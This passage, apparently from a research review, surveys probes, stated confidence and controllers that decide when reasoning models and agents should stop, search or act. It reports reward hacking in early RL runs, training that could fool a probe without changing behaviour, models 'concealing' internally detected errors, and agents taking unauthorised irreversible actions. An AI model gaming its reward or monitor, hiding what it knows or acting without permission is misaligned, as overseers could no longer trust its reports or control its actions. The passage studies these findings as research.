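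P(preferred response wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

Because the preference flips between real and invented people, the scorer has to combine what the response says with whether the person is familiar, rather than reward every denial. It separated all the pairs in the dataset correctly, with average scores of 2.08 and 0.36 for real people and 1.88 and 0.50 for invented ones.

The first reinforcement learning runs simply maximised the score, with unequal numbers of questions about real and invented people, and the model increasingly denied knowing real people. The score has no maximum, so the model could keep raising it beyond the scores of the preferred examples. In the successful version, kalomaze balanced the two kinds of question and rewarded responses whose scores matched the spread of scores among the preferred examples. After about 300 steps, the model treated fewer invented people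 as real and still answered questions about real people.

This supports Karpathy's idea that the information is already there for training to use. But it is a weak test of self-knowledge because the real people were chosen by their daily Wikipedia views, so the scorer may only have learned to tell famous names from unheard-of ones. That would not help with the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues describe.

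Training could also change the probe's reading instead of the model's behaviour. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state both rise when the model is uncertain, and the reward depends on a probe that reads only the first. Training could keep the first number low and leave the second unchanged. The probe would then indicate confidence, even though the model still guessed as before. The redundant directions that Ying and colleagues found make this plausible.

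The risk depends on the set-up and is greatest if training adjusts the weights directly to improve the probe's output. In GRPO and similar methods, the score is a number attached to each attempt, so training mainly favours text that scores well. If the scorer also processes that text with a frozen copy of the original network, changes to the trained model's hidden states can't alter the score a given text receives. Training can still lead the model to produce text that the scorer overrates, which is roughly what happened in the first runs.

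If the scorer is a probe that reads the hidden states of the model being trained, training can shift those states away from the ones the probe was fitted on. The results of Ren and colleagues are the closest evidence for this, and in their case no reward depended on the hidden states. A better score on the same probe is therefore poor evidence that training worked. To check, a developer would have to count how often the model searches on questions it gets wrong without searching, and how often on questions it gets right without searching.

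## Confidence during long reasoning and multi-step tool use

Most of the probes described so far read a model's hidden states once, just before or just after a short answer. Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens between those two points, and every token has its own hidden states. A gate can therefore use a new reading after each paragraph to determine whether the model should continue, answer or search. The right decision can change, for example when the next step requires a fact the model doesn't have.

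The model's written reasoning also affects its later steps, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. A sentence such as "I'm not sure about this date" can make a search more likely, even if the hidden states carried no signal of doubt about the date.

### Intermediate answers and early stopping

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" and tries another approach. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to tell which of these intermediate answers are correct. They used QwQ-32B and five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They split the reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model find the answer in each piece and judge whether it was correct. Then they trained a small probe to predict that judgment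 from the last-layer hidden state at the end of each piece.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. As with short answers, calibration transferred less well than ranking. On AIME competition problems, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76, close to the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME, but its calibration error was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. A stopping threshold chosen on one set of problems could therefore be badly wrong on another.

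Zhang and colleagues then stopped the same model at the first answer whose score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and the model wrote 24% fewer tokens. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to 5 points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but don't use this information efficiently. That fits Karpathy's picture, but there is a simpler explanation for the extra tokens. If training doesn't penalise length, the model has no reason to avoid rechecking a right answer, just as it has no reason to avoid a needless tool call when training doesn't penalise tool calls.

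Later methods often detect whether the model has settled on an answer, which is easier than detecting whether the answer is right. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that probes can identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer to some exam questions well before the written reasoning ends. In one example, the probe gave a very high probability to the model's final answer from the first step, while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term in the question. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses a probe to find, sentence by sentence, the point where the model settles on an answer. On every unfamiliar dataset, stopping the reasoning there lost less accuracy than stopping at a fixed point.

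A model can settle on a wrong answer, though. *Prune to Probe* (2026) stops the reasoning when small disturbances no longer change the decision, but warns that this rule may preserve an incorrect answer and shouldn't be used to check correctness. In *DyCon* (2026), a classifier trained to find the first correct answer was fairly accurate and saved many tokens, but it had often learned to recognise phrases such as "In conclusion" instead. A search trigger based on whether the model has settled on an answer would not fire on confident errors, where a search could help most.

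### How early the outcome is readable

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested how early a probe can predict whether the final answer will be right, using 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. After four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.84. The best baseline that used next-token entropy and length reached 0.59, after eight tokens.

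After only four tokens, the probe has little more than the question to work from. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a score based only on a problem's group would already have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group, so it detected more than the split between them, but each group still mixes two levels of difficulty.

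David also cut responses off at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit, so many of the errors may be unfinished answers. The probe seemed to get worse later in the reasoning because the easy problems were finished by then and the remaining ones were harder to tell apart, not because of the limit.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on hidden states with a classifier that counts words in the reasoning text. After the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.79 and the classifier had 0.59. The model rated its own confidence at an average of 4.87 out of 5 for right answers and 4.55 for wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors internally but conceals them.

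When the researchers used the probe's score to pick the best of 12 attempts at a problem, 62% of the picks were right, compared with 56% for random picks and 75% for the most common answer. Attempts at the same problem don't differ in difficulty, so the weak result suggests that much of the probe's success came from recognising hard problems rather than wrong attempts. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe didn't reliably separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem, although only 14 problems had both.

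Steering the model along the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, asking the model to try again lowered it, and copying hidden states from correct attempts into new ones made the output incoherent in some runs. Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal". The experiments don't quite establish this, because copying states between different texts could disrupt a model whether or not it uses the signal. A diagnostic signal may be enough for tool use, since the search supplies the correction.

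### A looped model

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports the most careful test of difficulty and visible text, on a small, unusual model. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times on every token. The tasks are artificial logic questions, in which the model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

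Kirin first read the hidden states just before the line with the final answer, then found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion earlier in the text. A probe there could succeed by checking an answer the model had already given. In the new test, the probe read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded responses in which a detector found a stated answer. The AUROCs for predicting the eventual result were:

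| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Length of the proof and of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Word counts from the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| The same text, read by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 |
| The same text, read by a fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 |

The probe on the hidden states did far better than the token probabilities, which Kirin calls surface features. But DeBERTa, a language model that saw only the text, did as well as the probe. If Kirin had compared the probe only with word counts, the hidden states would have seemed to hold information missing from the text. The gap that Yuan and colleagues found could be misleading in the same way. DeBERTa's result is not very stable, though. It fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last, and only 45 of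 the 412 responses were wrong.

Kirin then tested difficulty on 1,164 new questions. Token probabilities and six facts about the question gave an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states gave 0.683. Combining the two raised it to 0.734, but the 95% interval for this gain narrowly included zero.

Comparing a right and a wrong response to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. The probe scored the right response higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, but scoring by word counts did so in 75%. Both methods seem to have detected responses that would rush to an answer. In a larger set of pairs, the wrong response usually gave its answer sooner. The probe scored the right response higher in 76% of the pairs where this happened, but in only 52% of the rest. On grade school maths and on a related version of the model, the probe was not clearly better than chance at distinguishing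 right from wrong responses to the same question.

The probe was useful for choosing when to abstain. Answering only the 70% of questions with the best probe scores raised accuracy by 4.2 points. But once several finished samples were available, the early probe added nothing measurable beyond their agreement. None of Kirin's attempts to use the signal to improve the model's reasoning worked.

A looped model runs the same layers more than once, so a probe can be applied on each pass. At an early layer, a probe that ranks finished answers picked one that was best or tied for best 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, where chance was 28%. A similar probe also worked on an ordinary model, so the information can be read without looping.

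### Whether reasoning training improves self-knowledge

Reasoning could help a model notice that it lacks an answer, but training that rewards only right answers could also teach it to always give one. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the second effect with *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets in which some questions have no proper answer because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or a detail is missing. One example gives the dose of a medicine per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight.

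Two reasoning models declined unanswerable questions 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, even in maths and science. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it declined unanswerable questions no more often, and sometimes less. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then answered as if they had none, sometimes after inventing the detail missing from the question.

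*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem can't be solved but fail to decline it. This is close to Karpathy's description of the signal as "not wired up". However, recognising a badly posed problem is different from recognising a gap in one's own knowledge, and a web search can't supply a detail the user left out, such as the weight of their dog.

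Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking models to state their confidence. In 33 of 36 comparisons, reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on every measure of calibration and ranking. This was not just a result of better answers, since the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 on one set of factual questions (57% against 64%), but its stated confidence had a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

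The count of 33 may need correcting, because the paper's main tables give identical results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in its reasoning mode. Separate results still support the explanation. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and worsened when Yoon and colleagues removed steps such as backtracking. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt showed them how to reason this way.

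The two sets of results can both be right, because a model may be able to report its doubt when asked and still not act on it. Yoon and colleagues asked models for a confidence rating and forced some of them to reason about it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether models would decline to answer without being asked to.

Findings from 2026 are mixed. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that reasoning models' stated confidence follows their decision to answer more closely than it follows accuracy. Stated confidence still predicted accuracy better than output probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, probably because a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that more reasoning can inflate stated confidence, the opposite of what Yoon and colleagues saw. But it set the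 amount of reasoning through prompt instructions such as "brief 2–3 sentence chain of thought", which is quite different from training a model to reason at length.

Further training can correct much of the miscalibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) and Damani and colleagues both argue that calibration has to be trained directly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) does this by scoring the confidence a model states after it finishes reasoning. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 36%. The Brier score fell to 0.166, which is better than the 0.23 the model would get by stating 36% every time, so it did more than lower its confidence uniformly.

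This training can stall if the model initially states nearly the same confidence for everything, because reinforcement learning then has little variation to learn from. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first adds a round of fine-tuning to widen the range of stated confidence, and reports better calibration across 16 benchmarks.

Improving a model's stated confidence may not improve its tool calls, so the link between the two needs to be tested separately. In the When2Tool tests, asking models before they acted to reason about whether they needed a tool hurt accuracy most on the hard tasks.

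### One sentence of confidence or doubt

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, ran such a test by inserting the statement themselves. A model with a search or retrieval tool reasons about a question. Just before the reasoning ends, the researchers add either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model can then reason further before it answers or calls the tool. The two runs are identical up to the added sentence, so any systematic difference comes from that sentence. The researchers record only whether the model answers or calls the tool, and they never run the tool.

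One of the two properties they measured is *sensitivity*, the share of questions on which the model calls the tool after doubt minus the share after confidence. If a model calls the tool on 60 of 100 questions after doubt and 40 of 100 after confidence, its sensitivity is 20 percentage points.

*Targeting* is about which decisions change. Each model also answered every question once without tools. A changed decision counts as well targeted if the model now calls the tool on a question it got wrong alone, or answers a question it got right alone. The measures are

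well-targeted share = well-targeted changes / all changes

lift = well-targeted share − share expected from random changes

where a change is any difference from the decision the model made without an inserted sentence.

The main experiment covered nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families and two sets of questions that need several facts. Doubt led to more tool calls than confidence did in all 18 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 20.6 points. The median well-targeted share was 42%, and the median lift was only 2 points.

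Chance here is well below 50%, so the 42% is better than it sounds. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right alone, and 72 of 100 changed decisions are new tool calls (the share in this experiment). If the changes fell at random, about 22 of the new calls would be on questions the model gets wrong, and about 20 of the 28 new direct answers would be on questions it gets right, for a total of about 42 well-targeted changes.

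The table shows some of the variety, including two larger models that the researchers ran through their providers:

| Model | Sensitivity, MuSiQue | Lift, MuSiQue | Sensitivity, StrategyQA | Lift, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.0 | +18.8 | 22.2 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.3 | +6.8 | 38.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 24.2 | −7.9 | 7.3 | +5.9 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3 | −6.2 | 17.3 | +11.1 |
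| GLM-Z1-9B | 3.7 | −2.2 | 10.1 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.8 | +4.6 | 70.0 | −1.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4 | +1.2 | 53.0 | −0.1 |

The most sensitive models have low lift partly because of how lift is measured. A model that always followed the sentence would change every decision it could, so it could not be selective and its lift would be exactly zero. But many moderately sensitive models also had a lift near zero, even though they had plenty of room to be selective.

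The interruption itself doesn't seem to cause the effect. Cutting the reasoning and restarting it without a new sentence changed the rate of tool calls by a median of 0.3 points. Adding a sentence that expresses neither confidence nor doubt, "This is the answer I arrived at," usually had little effect, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's rate by 31.4 points on StrategyQA.

Without any inserted sentence, the models called the tool more often on questions they got wrong without it in 17 of 18 combinations. The median difference was 5.6 points, so ability and tool calls were already weakly linked. The inserted sentence changed decisions mostly independently of that link. Similarly, steering Gemma's abstention greatly changed how often the model answered but only slightly changed which questions it answered.

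Because this influence is strong but poorly targeted, the overall rate of tool calls is a misleading measure of success. Suppose a model fails on 30 of 100 questions and a new expression of doubt produces 20 extra calls. If the calls fall at random, on average 6 go to questions the model would fail and 14 are unnecessary. A developer who sees only the increase might think the model has become more aware of its limits. A model trained to often write "wait" and question itself might also search more without choosing its searches better, although Saxena and Upadhyay didn't test sentences the models wrote themselves.

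An outside controller could make use of the inserted sentence's strong influence on the model. The experiment inserted the same sentence on every question, regardless of difficulty. A program with an accurate probe could instead insert doubt only where it is justified, much as Probe&Prefill does at the start of a response. However, the model would follow an insertion based on a mistaken probe reading almost as readily as one based on a correct reading.

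The experiment has limits. It measures ability from a single attempt per question, and a call counts as appropriate even if the tool wouldn't have helped. On MuSiQue, the prompt already contained the relevant passages, so the tool could only select some of them.

### What one step passes to the next

An agent makes many such decisions in a row, and one component often hands its result to another. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the uncertainty behind a decision is usually lost in the handoff. In the paper's example, a component chooses among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the same top query both times, so whatever reads the results can't tell whether the choice was confident or nearly a tie.

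A model that continues its own text loses less of its confidence signal, because later tokens can still draw on the hidden states of earlier ones. The loss is greatest when a second model, or a fresh run of the first, receives only the text.

Shi and colleagues propose passing on some of the hidden states as well. To test whether this would preserve the uncertainty, they had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each HotpotQA question 20 times using web search. They then labelled each question by how much its answers varied in meaning. A classifier given the hidden states predicted this label better than one given the answer alone, the answer with a confidence score, or the answer with a written description of the uncertainty.

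This evidence supports only part of the proposal. It comes from one small model, and the classifier predicted a label instead of choosing what an agent should do next. The label is based on semantic entropy, which misses errors the model makes consistently. Hidden states are hard to pass between different models because the models represent information differently. A confidence score carries less information than a hidden state, but any program can read it.

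### Confidence over a whole task

Even perfectly calibrated confidence at each step doesn't determine how confident to be in the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, has a 90% chance of getting each one right, and correctly reports that probability every time. It gets all ten right 35% of the time if its errors are independent, but 90% of the time if they always occur together because one bad assumption spoils every step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point and reports that errors in real agent runs are linked.

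In a test of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the number of the current step. A controller may therefore learn little from an agent's stated confidence beyond how long the task has been running.

Averaging over a whole task can also hide errors in confidence. If an agent always states 70%, and is right 85% of the time early on and 55% later, it looks perfectly calibrated overall. Lin and colleagues measured calibration separately at checkpoints during the task and found late overconfidence that the average had hidden. They add that an estimate of whether stepping in now would change the outcome is more useful to a controller than the chance of failure. This is the same distinction as the one between need and utility.

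### When a controller should step in

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, measured that directly. They used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents complete tasks with tools and a user. At 1,036 decision points, they copied the state of the environment and tried each kind of action available: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task on its own. Each of the 3,115 results received a value of

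success − λ · cost − η · critical error

where λ and η set the penalties, and a critical error is an irreversible action without the required permission.

From these results they trained SURE-Act, a small language model that reads the recent conversation and predicts the value of each action. It uses the text and not the agent's hidden states. The table compares it with other rules on recorded decision points. Zero is the value of the best single action for each test set, repeated every time:

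| Rule | Average gain |
|---|---|
| SURE-Act | +0.009 |
| Stated confidence, with costs taken into account | +0.002 |
| Stated confidence alone | −0.011 |
| Entropy of the output | −0.009 |
| Agreement among samples | −0.007 |
| Always search | −0.007 |

Using confidence alone did worse than repeating one well-chosen action. When costs were also taken into account, stated confidence did about as well as that action, which agrees with the paid-expert experiment by You and colleagues. SURE-Act's lead is small and, given the uncertainty across types of task, could be zero.

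Better choices at single decision points did not lead to better performance on whole tasks. When SURE-Act controlled the agent throughout, it intervened at 93% of decision points and the benchmark score fell by 0.071. Liu and colleagues then had SURE-Act permanently return control to the agent once SURE-Act had chosen the same kind of action three times in a row. Interventions fell to 23%, and the score was 0.034 higher than the agent's score alone. The training data may explain the difference, because each example contained only one intervention, followed by the agent's normal behaviour.

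The gains on new types of task were 0.058, 0.022 and 0.025 for agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the gains for the two smaller agents could be due to the choice of tasks. It is also unclear how much the learned predictions contributed, since a fixed schedule of actions with about as many interventions did not do clearly worse. The labels were unstable too, as the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points when the researchers repeated the trials. Wherever they reported critical errors, which are irreversible actions that nobody had authorised, the controlled agent made more of them than the agent alone.
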